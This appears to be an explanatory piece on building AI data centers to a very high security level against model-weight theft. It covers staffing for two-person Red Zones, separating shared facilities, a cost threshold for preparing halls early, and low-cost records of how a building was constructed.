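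Suitable staff are also scarce. Keeping two fully vetted people in a Red Zone around the clock takes 336 working hours a week, or at least nine full-time employees, not counting cover for vacations. More staff would be needed to escort visiting technicians, and needed often, since Guo and Tomlinson note that hardware in AI data centers fails daily and sometimes hourly. A private company also can't investigate people as thoroughly as a government can. Thiergart and colleagues propose that employees fill in a private version of the US government's security clearance form, but they concede that developers may need government help to vet people well enough. State laws in California and Illinois may limit how closely a developer can monitor its staff.

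Shared buildings are harder to assess. The draft allows areas without access to protected information in the same facility as a Red Zone, so other tenants don't automatically rule out a site. It does not yet specify whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building, or how to separate power, cooling and fire suppression that serve more than one Red Zone. A developer that signs a lease today has to guess these requirements, and the safest guess is that it will need a whole building.

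The strongest objection is that current models may not need this level of security. Anthropic, for example, recommends security roughly at SL4 only for AI much more capable than today's. If a model's theft would mainly help a competitor, spending heavily to stop a billion-dollar state operation makes little sense.

Thiergart and colleagues argue that developers can't add SL5 protections quickly once they need them, though they don't claim that every current model needs SL5. Chip designers have to include security features years before production, and builders have to plan the shielding before the walls go up. A data center leased in 2026 for five years will still be in use in 2031, well after the date by which the task force wants SL5 to be possible.

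This is a good argument for preparing some buildings, but it doesn't justify preparing all of them. A developer can compare the costs:

prepare now if: chance of needing SL5 × cost of upgrading later > cost of preparing now

Suppose preparing a hall during construction costs $10 million and rebuilding it later costs $50 million. Preparation pays if the chance of needing SL5 during the lease is above 20%. But the rebuilding might also close the hall for six months. For the example cluster of 16,000 chips at $32,000 an hour, the idle machines would add about $140 million, which lowers the threshold to about 5%. If the developer can use the chips elsewhere in the meantime, the threshold stays closer to 20%. (All these costs are invented, and real ones could change the answer.)

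A developer that finds the full preparation too expensive can still collect evidence of how the building was built. It can ask the builder to photograph every wall before closing it, keep a log of everyone who enters the site, and let an independent observer choose materials at random for inspection. These steps cost little compared with shielding, and without them a later inspector would have to open the walls or trust the builder's word. However, they don't make the building an SL5 facility.
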